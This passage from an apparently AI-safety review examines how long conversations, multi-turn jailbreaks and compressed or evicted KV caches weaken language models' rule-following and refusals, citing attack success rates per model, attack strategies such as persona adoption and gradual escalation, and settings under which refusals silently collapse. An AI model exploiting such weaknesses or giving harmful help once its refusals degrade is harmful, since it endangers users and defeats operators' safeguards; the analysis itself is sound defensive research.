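| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 |
| No headings | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
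| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

The results only partly fit the claim. Most of the decline comes from the rule against bullet points, though Mistral's compliance with the rule against code blocks also dropped sharply. Compliance with the other three prohibitions barely changed. Qwen followed the requirement to end with an audit tag in fewer than half of its trials from the start, and Nemotron got better at all three requirements as the conversation continued. A detailed technical report lends itself to bullet points and code blocks far more than to the word "however", so how strong a habit the rule opposes may matter more than whether the rule is a prohibition. The bullet-point rule was also not purely a prohibition, since the policy file told the model to use numbered lists.

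Gamage reports the share of trials in which each of the 12 models broke at least one rule. Without extra tools, this share rose between turn 5 and turn 25 for seven models, fell for three and stayed the same for two. It rose from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B and fell from 10% to 3% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in every trial at every length.

Gamage attributes the fading to the dilution of attention described earlier. The rules stayed in the context throughout, unlike rules that a summary leaves out. A statistical model fitted to 4,004 trials supports this explanation. Failures increased with the number of tokens, and the number of turns had no clear effect once Gamage accounted for tokens.

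By contrast, another part of the experiment suggests that the amount of text alone does not explain the rule-breaking. Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools to the context, which raised the share of trials with a broken rule by 13 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 in Llama 3.3 70B. Slightly longer descriptions of neutral monitoring tools produced only 38% of that increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama. If the amount of text were responsible, the neutral descriptions should have raised the share at least as much. However, each condition had only about 180 trials per model, so Llama's 7-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 9 points. The experiment is too small to reliably separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its content when the differences are this small.

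Another possible explanation is that the model imitates its own earlier replies. A model that has started ten replies with "STATUS:" has ten examples to follow. If it has used bullet points once by mistake, it has an example of that too, but a reply that avoids them contains no visible sign of the rule. Gamage acknowledges that the study cannot separate this self-imitation from dilution. One way to separate them would be to replace the model's earlier replies with flawless ones before asking for the report.

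It is uncertain how much of this applies to safety rules. Gamage chose formatting rules because a program can check them and safety training does not cover them. Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points has the same structure as a ban on disclosing passwords. But models don't tend to disclose passwords the way they tend to use bullet points, and safety training may reinforce a ban on disclosure. The model also read the formatting rules in a file, whereas operators usually put their rules in the system prompt. Gamage says the next step is to test security rules directly.

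The most useful result for safety testers may be that compliance fell within about 35,000 tokens, the length of the longest trials and far below the context windows of current models. Gamage recommends repeating the rules every few turns, before compliance has dropped below half. This is easy to do and plausible, but the study did not test it in any of its three conditions.

### More turns with the same information

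In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of turns more cleanly, though they measured accuracy rather than safety. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including Python programming, database queries and elementary maths, into small pieces. In one condition, the model received all the pieces as a list in a single prompt. In another, a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Both conditions used the same pieces, so rewording or missing information cannot explain a lower score in the conversation.

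Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions arrived over several turns than when they arrived all at once. This was despite scoring that favoured the conversations, since the model could attempt an answer at every turn and only its best attempt counted. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, where there is usually little extra text to explain it.

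The models' reliability fell more than their capability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The 90th-percentile score fell by 15%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. In the transcripts, models attempted a full answer too early, guessed the missing details, and then relied on their wrong answer when the correct details arrived, which may explain the drop in reliability. As in Gamage's study, the models' earlier replies contributed to the failures.

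Newer models still have this weakness. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss was 33%, down from 39%. Python programming improved most, with some models losing 10 to 20%. The team recommends asking the model to summarise all the requests, then starting a new conversation from that summary.

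This effect could improve or reduce safety. A model that loses track of a harmful task is less useful to an attacker, but one that fails to connect an early message with a later one may miss a warning sign. In either case, greater variability would make a single run of each test conversation less informative, because a model that responds safely once may not do so the next time.

### An attacker who adapts

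In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. Each model received 2,006 single-turn attack prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker could rephrase a request after a refusal, adopt a persona, split a task into pieces or escalate gradually. The table shows the attack success rate for nine of the models.

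| Model | Single-turn, % | Multi-turn, % |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

The other six models (four Claude models and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4) had multi-turn rates between 12% and 16%. With about 466 attacks per model, each rate has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, so their exact order means little.

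A single-turn test would therefore have ranked the models very differently. GPT-5.4 looked far safer than Nova 2 Lite on individual prompts, but in conversation attackers succeeded three times as often against it. All three Nova models did 26 to 35 percentage points better in the multi-turn test.

The reversal in the Nova models' results more likely comes from the two tests using different attacks than from conversation making the models safer. An attacker in a conversation can open with the prompt that works best on its own, so having more turns should never make a well-equipped attacker less successful. Cisco's researchers built the prompt collection partly from prompts with high success rates, and many of these prompts use a fixed trick such as impersonating another AI system. The Nova models may be unusually vulnerable to those tricks. The comparison is good evidence that one test cannot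 replace the other, but weaker evidence about how conversation affects a model.

Repeated attempts could also explain much of the increase in other models. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For Claude Opus 4.5, p is 2.19%, and five attempts would give 10.5%, close to the 11.2% that Conley and Chang measured. For Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, five attempts would give 87.6%, against a measured 88.3%. For GPT-5.4, five attempts would give only 13%, about half the measured rate. The choice of five is arbitrary, and real attempts are not independent, so the close matches may be coincidences. Still, a multi-turn rate can be several times the single-turn rate even if the model's safeguards are just as strong in the last turn as in the first. A fairer baseline would give the single-turn attacker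 the same number of attempts, each in a new conversation.

Success depended less on the strategy than on the model. Average success rates across models ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play, while the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points within each strategy. Turning on reasoning roughly halved the multi-turn success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast. Fu and colleagues found a similar benefit from higher reasoning effort with long prompts.

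Conley and Chang tested the models without an operator's system prompt or content filters. Chang told Help Net Security (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*) that these protections reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. Cisco sells such protections, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. It also reports that multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn attacks.

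To separate the causes, a team could measure the response to the same harmful request in five conditions:

1. The request alone.
2. The request after harmless text in a single message.
3. The request after a harmless conversation of the same length.
4. The request at the end of a recorded attack on another model.
5. The request from a live attacker who adapts to each reply.

The first step adds tokens, the second adds turns, the third adds hostile content, and the last adds adaptation. *When Refusals Fail* roughly covers the first step, and Laban and colleagues cover the effect of turns on harmless tasks. Cisco compares only the first and last conditions, with different requests in each.

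### Long conversations with people in distress

Safeguards can also fail in long conversations when nobody is attacking them. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it gives an answer that violates the safeguards. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reported that the statement came amid a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, who say that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son.

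The statement is credible evidence that the problem existed, because OpenAI can observe far more long conversations than any outside researcher and had little to gain from admitting it. The statement does not indicate how common such failures were or how many messages preceded them. The example also does not separate the effects of length and number of turns from those of the user's changing emotional state.

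A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models and introduce parental controls. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later claimed that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

A further OpenAI update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), describes new training to recognise risk that emerges gradually, when an earlier message changes the meaning of a later, apparently ordinary request. It also introduces "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant warnings from one conversation to another for a limited time. In OpenAI's internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those involving harm to others.

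OpenAI does not give the rates before and after the update, or make clear whether 50% is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. Even if it is a relative increase, which is the more favourable reading, the earlier rate of safe responses on the suicide and self-harm cases was at most 67%, because a higher rate could not rise by half without exceeding 100%. That is well below the 95% claimed for GPT-5, probably because OpenAI designed the newer test around difficult cases. The two figures therefore cannot be used to measure how much ChatGPT improved between the two announcements, and neither measures how its reliability changes as a conversation grows.

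## Storing the cache at lower precision

The experiments on documents and conversations changed what the model read. Quantization leaves the text alone and changes the numbers that the server stores for it. An operator can switch it on without deciding which tokens matter, and users cannot see that it is on. (Developers also quantize a model's weights, a different operation with its own safety findings. In the experiments below, the weights keep their normal precision.)

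### How rounding works

With b bits, a server can distinguish 2^b values. Uniform quantization spaces these values evenly between the smallest and largest numbers in a block. Agrawal and Mayer, in *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving*, give the usual formulas:

$$s = \frac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{2^b - 1}, \qquad q = \text{round}\left(\frac{x - x_{\min}}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = q\,s + x_{\min}$$

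The server divides a block's range into equal steps and stores each number as its distance from the block's minimum, rounded to a whole number of steps. It also keeps the step size and the minimum so that it can recover an approximate value later. For example, if a block runs from −1 to 2 and the server uses 2 bits, the step is 1, the only possible values are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a stored 0.4 comes back as 0.

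Rounding changes each number by at most half a step. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, their mean square is s²/12, where s is the step size. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step size, which roughly quadruples the mean squared error.

### How many numbers share a scale

The most extreme numbers in a block set the step for all the others, so it matters which numbers share a block. A layer's cached keys form a table with one row per token and one column per channel, where a channel is one dimension of the key vector. There are four common ways to divide the table:

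- Per-tensor: one scale for the whole layer.
- Per-token: one scale for each row.
- Per-channel: one scale for each column.
- Per-group: one scale for a set of neighbouring channels, such as 64 ("Group-64").

Smaller blocks usually have smaller steps, but the server must store a scale and a minimum for each block. These take 16 bits each, which adds half a bit per number under Group-64.

The choice matters because a few channels, called outlier channels, have a much wider range of values than the rest. Suppose an outlier channel has a range of 100 and a channel that matters for refusals has a range of 2. If they share a 4-bit scale, the step is 100/15, or about 6.7. The second channel's values then usually all round to the same level, which erases any difference between harmful and harmless requests in that channel. With its own scale, the second channel has a step of about 0.13 and can use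 all 16 levels.

The loss can be sudden. On the shared scale, the second channel has six or seven levels at 8 bits, two or three at 6 bits, and usually one at 4 bits. Per-token scales don't solve this, because every token's row includes the outlier channel.

KIVI, a widely used quantizer, uses per-channel scales for keys and per-token scales for values because, as Agrawal and Mayer explain, outliers in the keys sit in particular channels, while outliers in the values sit in particular tokens. It also keeps the newest tokens at full precision in a buffer, and compresses the oldest of them when the buffer fills. Agrawal and Mayer did not measure refusals, but in their benchmark of question answering, summarization and similar tasks, 4-bit KIVI had the most stable quality across two models.

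Other methods, such as TurboQuant, rotate each vector before rounding it, which spreads an outlier over all the channels. Rotating the query in the same way leaves its dot product with the key unchanged.

FP8 is instead a floating-point format. Each 8-bit number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a mantissa that holds its digits. The e4m3 variant has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and e5m2 has 5 and 2. In e5m2, the values from 1 up to 2 are 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, and the values from 64 up to 128 are 64, 80, 96 and 112. Because the rounding error grows with the number, a channel of small values keeps its precision next to an outlier, which is rounded more coarsely. The serving program vLLM supports FP8 caches.

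### Refusals in eleven models

Xu and colleagues tested how quantizing the cache affects refusals in 11 open-weight chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 1,894 prompts: 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, 320 more from HarmBench, 63 prompts of their own, 450 from XSTest, and 541 from IFEval. XSTest mixes unsafe questions with safe ones that look dangerous, and IFEval measures whether a model follows formatting instructions.

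In the main experiments, the researchers simulated quantization by rounding each key and value with a per-token scale and converting it back before the attention step. The models had no system prompt and always chose the most likely next token. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, labelled each answer as a refusal or compliance.

The main measure, ConditionalFlip, is the share of requests refused with the full cache that the model answers at b bits:

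$$\text{ConditionalFlip}_b = \frac{\text{number refused with the full cache and answered at } b \text{ bits}}{\text{number refused with the full cache}}$$

The table shows the results on AdvBench. The last two columns show perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text, divided by its value with the full cache.

| Model | Refusals, full cache, % | Flip, 8 bits, % | Flip, 4 bits, % | Flip, 3 bits, % | Flip, 2 bits, % | Perplexity ratio, 4 bits | Perplexity ratio, 3 bits |
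|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0 | 0.2 | 90.3 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 6,900 | 10,700 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 | 2.7 | 15.2 | 17.1 | 80.2 | 1.03 | 1.35 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 93.1 | 1.10 | 2.58 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 20.1 | 83.1 | 1.03 | 1.26 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 43.7 | 98.0 | 1.19 | 4.95 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 51.6 | 85.5 | 1.09 | 9.06 |
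| Yi-1.5-34B | 94.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 87.2 | 1.03 | 2.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 58.1 | 1.12 | 4.81 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 91.8 | 1.02 | 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 98.4 | 1.10 | 3.63 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

The models fail at very different precisions. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, while Gemma-2-9B lost almost none down to 3 bits (0.8%) but 91.8% at 2 bits. HarmBench gave similar results for each model. An operator therefore cannot infer a safe setting for one model from another of similar size. Larger models did better at 4 bits than smaller models in the same family, but none of the 11 was safe at 2 bits.

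Xu and colleagues conclude that no bit width is safe for every model. That is clearly true at 4 bits and below. At 8 bits, the largest loss on AdvBench was 3.2%. Mixtral-8x7B lost 10.0% on HarmBench at 8 bits, but its total refusal rate fell by only about one percentage point because it also refused some requests it had previously answered.

The results also hold when the models sample tokens randomly instead of always choosing the most likely one. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's loss was between 14% and 19% across three runs, and Qwen2.5-7B's stayed close to 90%.

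### How silent the losses are

Xu and colleagues call the loss silent because an operator who monitors perplexity would miss it. Their main example is Mistral-7B, which lost 50 of its 328 refusals at 4 bits while its perplexity rose by 3%. Yi-1.5-9B had a smaller loss of 5.4% with a similar rise in perplexity.

The largest losses of refusals came with large rises in perplexity, so any operator who checked perplexity would have rejected these settings. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose from 6.5 to 1,803 at 6 bits and to about 45,000 at 4 bits. DeepSeek-7B lost half its refusals at 3 bits, where its perplexity rose ninefold. At 2 bits, every model's perplexity was about ten times its baseline or higher.

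Perplexity is still a poor guide to safety. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose almost fivefold at 3 bits, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals. For these 11 models, a large rise in perplexity was a good reason to reject a setting, but a small rise did not show that refusals were intact.

Mistral-7B's total refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, or by 6 requests. Since the model stopped refusing 50 requests, it must also have started refusing about 44 that it had answered with the full cache. ConditionalFlip does not count these new refusals. Mixtral-8x7B's total refusal rate was 72.7% both with the full cache and at 4 bits, despite a ConditionalFlip of 10.6%.

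The compressed Mistral would thus refuse an attacker almost as often as before, though for partly different requests. This could still be dangerous if the newly answered requests were more harmful than the newly refused ones, but "collapse" is too strong a word. Many of the requests may be so borderline for Mistral that any small disturbance would change whether it refuses. A useful control would be to sample two answers to each request from the uncompressed model and count how often only one is a refusal.

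Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B clearly refused less often with a lower-precision cache. On AdvBench, Qwen's total refusal rate fell from 99% to 10% at 4 bits, and Gemma's fell from 99% to 8% at 2 bits. It is less clear what these two models' answers contain when they no longer refuse.

### Harmful answers or broken text

A flipped label could mean that the model gave usable harmful instructions, or that it produced gibberish that the classifier, WildGuard, mistook for compliance. To check the classifier, two annotators labelled 200 answers from four models without knowing which model or cache setting had produced each one. They counted an answer as compliance only if it gave some actionable harmful help, and counted gibberish as a refusal. They confirmed 62 of the 68 answers that WildGuard had labelled as compliance.

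Xu and colleagues also report that human labels change the headline rates by less than half a point, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The corrected rates for Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B match the result of changing a single label per model. The researchers therefore seem to have corrected only the answers that the annotators read and kept WildGuard's labels for the rest, in which case the rates could hardly have changed.

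Other results suggest that Qwen2.5-7B's answers at 4 bits were mostly broken. Its perplexity was about 45,000, which means it could barely predict ordinary text. It met all the formatting instructions in 17% of IFEval prompts, down from 70%. On XSTest, it answered 60.4% of the unsafe questions that it had refused before, but it also refused 97.2% of the safe questions, up from 4.8%, so a greater willingness to help does not explain the change.

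The same combination appeared in other models at 2 bits. Yi-1.5-9B's refusals of safe questions rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, while it lost 54.9% of its refusals of unsafe ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The models may instead have produced gibberish, which WildGuard labelled as a refusal after a safe question and as compliance after an unsafe one. The annotators' results are evidence against this, but the published figures pool all four models, so they don't show how many of Qwen's answers were usable.

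Garbled text can also hide a loss of refusals. When Xu and colleagues quantized only Llama-3.1-8B's keys to 3 bits, the model lost 18 refusals, compared with 8 when they quantized both keys and values. In 16 cases, the model answered a harmful request when only the keys were quantized but apparently refused it when the values were quantized too. The answers were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters, while the apparent refusals were much less coherent and averaged 76. The researchers conclude that WildGuard had mistaken garbled text for refusals.

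ConditionalFlip can therefore be too high or too low when the output is badly damaged. It is easiest to interpret when the model still writes normally, as Mistral-7B probably did at 4 bits. A replication should score coherence and harmfulness separately, as Arditi and colleagues did when they removed the refusal direction.

### FP8 and speculative decoding

The most practically relevant result comes from a test in vLLM on an ordinary Nvidia graphics card. Xu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 AdvBench requests, and it refused 99 of them with a 16-bit cache. With an FP8 cache in the e5m2 format, it answered 30 of those 99 (a ConditionalFlip of 30.3%). With the more precise e4m3 format, it answered 7 (7.1%, 95% confidence interval 3.5% to 13.9%).

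Both formats use 8 bits, yet the same model lost only 0.2% of its refusals under simulated uniform 8-bit quantization. A label such as "8-bit cache" therefore doesn't specify the setting well enough for a safety test. The result also shows that the problem is not confined to simulations or extreme compression. However, it covers only one model, which was also the most fragile at 4 bits. The researchers don't report perplexity for the FP8 runs, so it is unclear whether an operator would have noticed the problem.

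Xu and colleagues also checked whether speculative decoding would reveal the damage. This common method speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. The researchers used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to draft up to 5 tokens at a time, and quantized only the cache of the 7-billion-parameter model that checked the drafts.

| Large model's cache | Refusals on AdvBench, % | Drafted tokens accepted, % | Tokens per second |
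|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 87.5 | 38.8 | 25.3 |
| 8-bit | 85.0 | 38.6 | 20.6 |
| 4-bit | 0.0 | 23.5 | 17.0 |
| 3-bit | 0.0 | 43.4 | 24.2 |

At 3 bits, the model refused nothing, yet the acceptance rate and speed both looked healthy. At 4 bits, the acceptance rate fell by 15 points and speed fell by a third, which an attentive operator might well investigate. The entropy of the large model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty, rose by more than 75% at both settings, so it would have been a better warning sign.

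With the 16-bit cache, the baseline in this experiment, the combined system refused 63.2% of the researchers' 19 plainest harmful requests, while the large model alone refused 94.7%. These rates should match, because correct speculative decoding produces the same text as the large model alone when that model always picks its most likely token. Something else must have differed between the two experiments, so the exact rates are less reliable than the contrast within the table.

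### Longer prompts

Xu and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt makes the damage worse by placing 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before AdvBench requests. They used 4-bit caches and 100 requests for each of two models, and measured a new full-cache baseline at each length.

Qwen2.5-7B lost between 91% and 100% of its refusals at every length. It lost 90.3% even without filler, so there was almost no room for a further increase. Mistral-7B lost between 1.5% and 13.8%, with no clear trend and always less than the 15.2% it lost without filler. Each figure is based on about 63 refusals, so a loss of 10% has a margin of error of roughly 7 points.

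Mistral's results are mild evidence that context length and quantization don't interact strongly up to 8,192 tokens. They provide little evidence about contexts of 100,000 tokens, where operators have the most reason to compress the cache.

The type of scale might matter here too. With per-token scales, adding text doesn't change the step for tokens already in the cache, but a longer text is more likely to contain an extreme value, which with a per-tensor scale would widen the step for every token, including those in the system prompt. Results from a filler test with one type of scale may therefore not hold for another.

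### Why refusals might be more fragile than perplexity

Xu and colleagues' explanation begins with the evidence that refusals depend on a small number of directions in a model's activations, while perplexity depends on the whole representation. Let h be an activation with d dimensions, let $\Pi_S h$ be the part of it that lies in a refusal-related subspace S with |S| dimensions, and suppose that rounding adds noise of the same strength σ² to every dimension. The ratio of signal to noise within the subspace is then

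$$\text{SNR}_S = \frac{\lVert \Pi_S h \rVert^2 / |S|}{\sigma^2} = \alpha\,\text{SNR}_{\text{full}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert \Pi_S h \rVert^2 / |S|}{\lVert h \rVert^2 / d}$$

Here α is the ratio of the average signal per dimension in the subspace to the average in the whole activation. If α is 0.01, the same noise is 100 times as large relative to the refusal signal as relative to the whole activation.

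The paper's abstract says that refusal features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to quantization noise. The main text makes only a conditional claim, that if the refusal directions carry that much less signal than average, this would explain why refusals can fail while perplexity barely changes. The equation follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't show that α is that small.

The researchers also measured the rounding error along the refusal direction in each model's most sensitive layer. It was 8.2 times as large in Qwen2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B. But Qwen's total rounding error was also 4.5 times as large, so the share of its error along the refusal direction was less than twice Mistral's. This suggests that Qwen suffered more damage overall and that its error was only modestly more concentrated in the refusal direction. It is unclear how the researchers projected the error onto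 the refusal direction, which lies in the residual stream and so has more dimensions than the keys and values in these models.

The evidence is better on which part of the cache matters. Quantizing only Qwen2.5-7B's keys to 4 bits eliminated 92.2% of its refusals, while quantizing only its values eliminated 0.6%. An error in a key changes a score inside the attention formula's exponential, so it can redirect attention to different tokens, whereas an error in a value only changes what gets averaged. Keys also have more extreme outlier channels than values. The difference was much smaller in Mistral-7B, which lost 11.6% of its refusals when only keys were quantized and 8.8% when only values were.

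The models also differed in where their flipped answers first departed from the original refusals. All 465 of Qwen's flipped answers at 4 bits differed at the first token. Only 8% of Mistral's did, and the median position of its first difference was the sixth token.

The outlier explanation fits FP8 less well. FP8 values don't share an evenly spaced grid, so a large channel doesn't force coarse steps on a small one. Qwen's losses with FP8 more likely come from coarse rounding of the large values themselves.

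### Predicting which fix will work

If outlier channels were the main problem, giving every channel its own scale should restore most refusals. Per-Channel Reduction (PCR) measures how far it does so in one layer:

$$\text{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{flip rate with per-channel scales}}{\text{flip rate with a per-tensor scale}}$$

Per-channel scales reduced the flip rate from 68.8% to 31.2% in Qwen2.5-7B's first layer (a PCR of 54.5%) and from 5.4% to zero in Gemma-2-9B's most sensitive layer (a PCR of 100%).

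Xu and colleagues prove a related result for rounding error. With a shared scale, every channel has a mean squared error of R²/12(2^b − 1)², where R is the widest channel's range. With its own scale, a channel of range R_c has an error of R_c²/12(2^b − 1)². The number of bits cancels out, and the average reduction over the refusal-related channels S is

$$\text{PCR}_{\text{MSE}} = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c \in S}\frac{R_c^2}{R^2}$$

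For the channel with a range of 2 next to the outlier with a range of 100, the formula gives 1 − 0.0004, or nearly 100%. For a refusal-related channel with a range of 95, it gives about 10%. The formula assumes that errors spread evenly over a step, which is reasonable when a channel covers many levels. This assumption fails when a channel falls into a single bin, so the formula is least accurate for the most damaged channels. It also describes rounding error, which may not be proportional to the number of lost refusals.

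To choose a fix for a new model, Xu and colleagues recommend four steps, which take about 35 minutes on one GPU:

1. Quantize one layer at a time and measure lost refusals on at least 50 prompts, to find the most sensitive layer.
2. Count how many layers cause losses above 10% and 20% on their own.
3. Compute PCR in the most sensitive layer, using 20 prompts or more.
4. Choose a fix. If PCR is below 30%, keep the sensitive layers at 16 bits. Between 30% and 70%, keep the worst layer at 16 bits and use Group-64 for the rest. Above 70%, use Group-64 alone, or combine it with 16-bit layers if four or more layers cause losses above 20%.

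The first step is useful regardless of PCR's merits. It showed that Qwen2.5-7B's losses came mainly from its first layer, while many individual layers caused losses above 10% in Mistral-7B (12 of 32) and Yi-1.5-9B (33 of 48). The evidence for the PCR thresholds is much weaker.

No model in the main results has a PCR below 30%; the lowest is 50.0%, for Yi-1.5-9B. The paper therefore has no clear example of one of its three failure modes, in which refusals depend on the outlier channels themselves. It is also hard to see why such a model would fail as the theory describes, since a channel that sets the scale already uses the full range of quantization levels.

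Xu and colleagues report that PCR predicted the right kind of fix for every model on 200 new prompts, but this test was easy to pass. Mixtral-8x7B's PCR was 40% on the original prompts and 89% on the new ones, and they counted the prediction as correct because both values were above 30%. Every model's PCR was above 30%, so always predicting a value above 30% would have done just as well.

The two models at the centre of the paper also change categories when the prompts change. Qwen2.5-7B's PCR rises from 54.5% on the researchers' own prompts to 74.2% on AdvBench, while Mistral-7B's falls from 76.9% to 64.4%. Only two of Qwen's layers cause losses above 20%, so an operator relying on the AdvBench figure would use Group-64 alone, which barely helps Qwen and leaves a loss of 88.2% at 4 bits. Some of the other PCR values are based on very few cases, such as Gemma-2-9B's 100%, which comes from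 three flipped prompts.

PCR is based on the assumption that giving keys per-channel scales will help. KIVI does this, so it provides another test. At 2 bits, PCR was only weakly related to the share of losses KIVI prevented, with a rank correlation of 0.14 across the eight models tested. KIVI prevented 97% of the losses in Gemma-2-9B, as predicted, but only 22% in DeepSeek-7B (PCR 87.5%) and 43% in Yi-1.5-9B (PCR 50.0%). Xu and colleagues acknowledge that other factors must matter at low precision.

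### How well the fixes work

The fixes did much better than the method for choosing them. The table shows the AdvBench results for the nine models in the main study. The last column gives the loss without any fix at the next higher precision tested on AdvBench.

| Model and bits | Fix | Flip before, % | Flip after, % | Share of loss prevented, % | Flip at next higher precision, no fix, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
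| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | First two layers at 16 bits | 90.3 | 1.9 | 97.8 | 0.2 (8 bits) |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 | Group-64 | 91.8 | 2.7 | 97.0 | 0.8 (3 bits) |
| Mistral-Small-24B, 2 | Group-64 | 46.2 | 2.5 | 94.5 | 1.2 (3 bits) |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 | Group-64 | 51.6 | 7.6 | 85.3 | 3.7 (4 bits) |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8 | 6.9 | 84.2 | 4.8 (4 bits) |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 | Group-64 | 19.9 | 5.4 | 72.6 | 5.4 (4 bits) |
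| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 | Group-64 | 10.2 | 4.2 | 59.0 | 3.2 (8 bits) |
| Mistral-7B, 4 | Group-64 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 52.0 | 2.7 (8 bits) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 | Group-64 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Too few losses to measure | 0.2 (8 bits) |

The fixes prevented 52.0% to 97.8% of the losses in the eight models with a substantial problem, but didn't always follow the four-step rules. Under those rules, Yi-1.5-9B's PCR of 50.0% means one layer should stay at 16 bits, but the researchers used Group-64 alone.

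Using more bits worked at least as well as the fix in every model, and in five of them one extra bit was enough. Group-64 can still be worthwhile when memory is very tight, since it adds about half a bit per number. A targeted fix also benefits Qwen2.5-7B, because one more bit would probably not have helped it. The model lost 83.3% of its plain refusals at 5 bits on the researchers' own prompts.

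Keeping whole layers at 16 bits costs more memory than the paper suggests. Xu and colleagues give an overhead of 7% for Qwen2.5-7B, which is simply the share of layers kept at 16 bits. Compared with a uniform 4-bit cache, the cache grows by 21%:

$$\frac{2 \times 16 + 26 \times 4}{28 \times 4} \approx 1.21$$

The reported overhead for Phi-3.5-mini is 47%, but the same calculation gives a cache three times as large as a uniform 3-bit one, with an average of 9.1 bits per number. An ordinary 8-bit cache would be smaller, and Phi lost only 0.6% of its refusals with one.

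KIVI is another practical option. At 4 bits, it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss from 90.3% to 13.8% and Mistral-7B's from 15.2% to 9.5%, and it never increased the loss in any of the eight models. The headline figures come from a fairly crude quantizer, so an operator who already uses KIVI should expect less damage at the same number of bits. Rotation is less dependable, since it made Qwen's refusals worse at 2 bits. A system prompt asking for safe behaviour helped at 3 and 4 bits. At 2 bits, it reduced Mistral's loss by 35 percentage points but increased Qwen's by 11.

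All these refusal rates come from one team, which has published its code. The most useful replication would repeat the FP8 test on several models, with more prompts and much longer contexts, and count new refusals as well as lost ones. It would also need to include adversarial prompts, since most of the requests in this study are direct.

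## Deleting tokens from the cache

Eviction deletes the keys and values of some tokens, whereas rounding keeps an approximate record of every token. The model can no longer attend to the deleted tokens, so an operator's rule, or half of a harmful request, can disappear from the cache even though it is still in the text.

### Scoring tokens

Most eviction methods assume that a token which has attracted little attention so far will attract little later. They give each earlier token j a score, such as the total attention it receives from a window W of recent tokens:

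$$s_j = \sum_{t \in W} a_{t,j}$$

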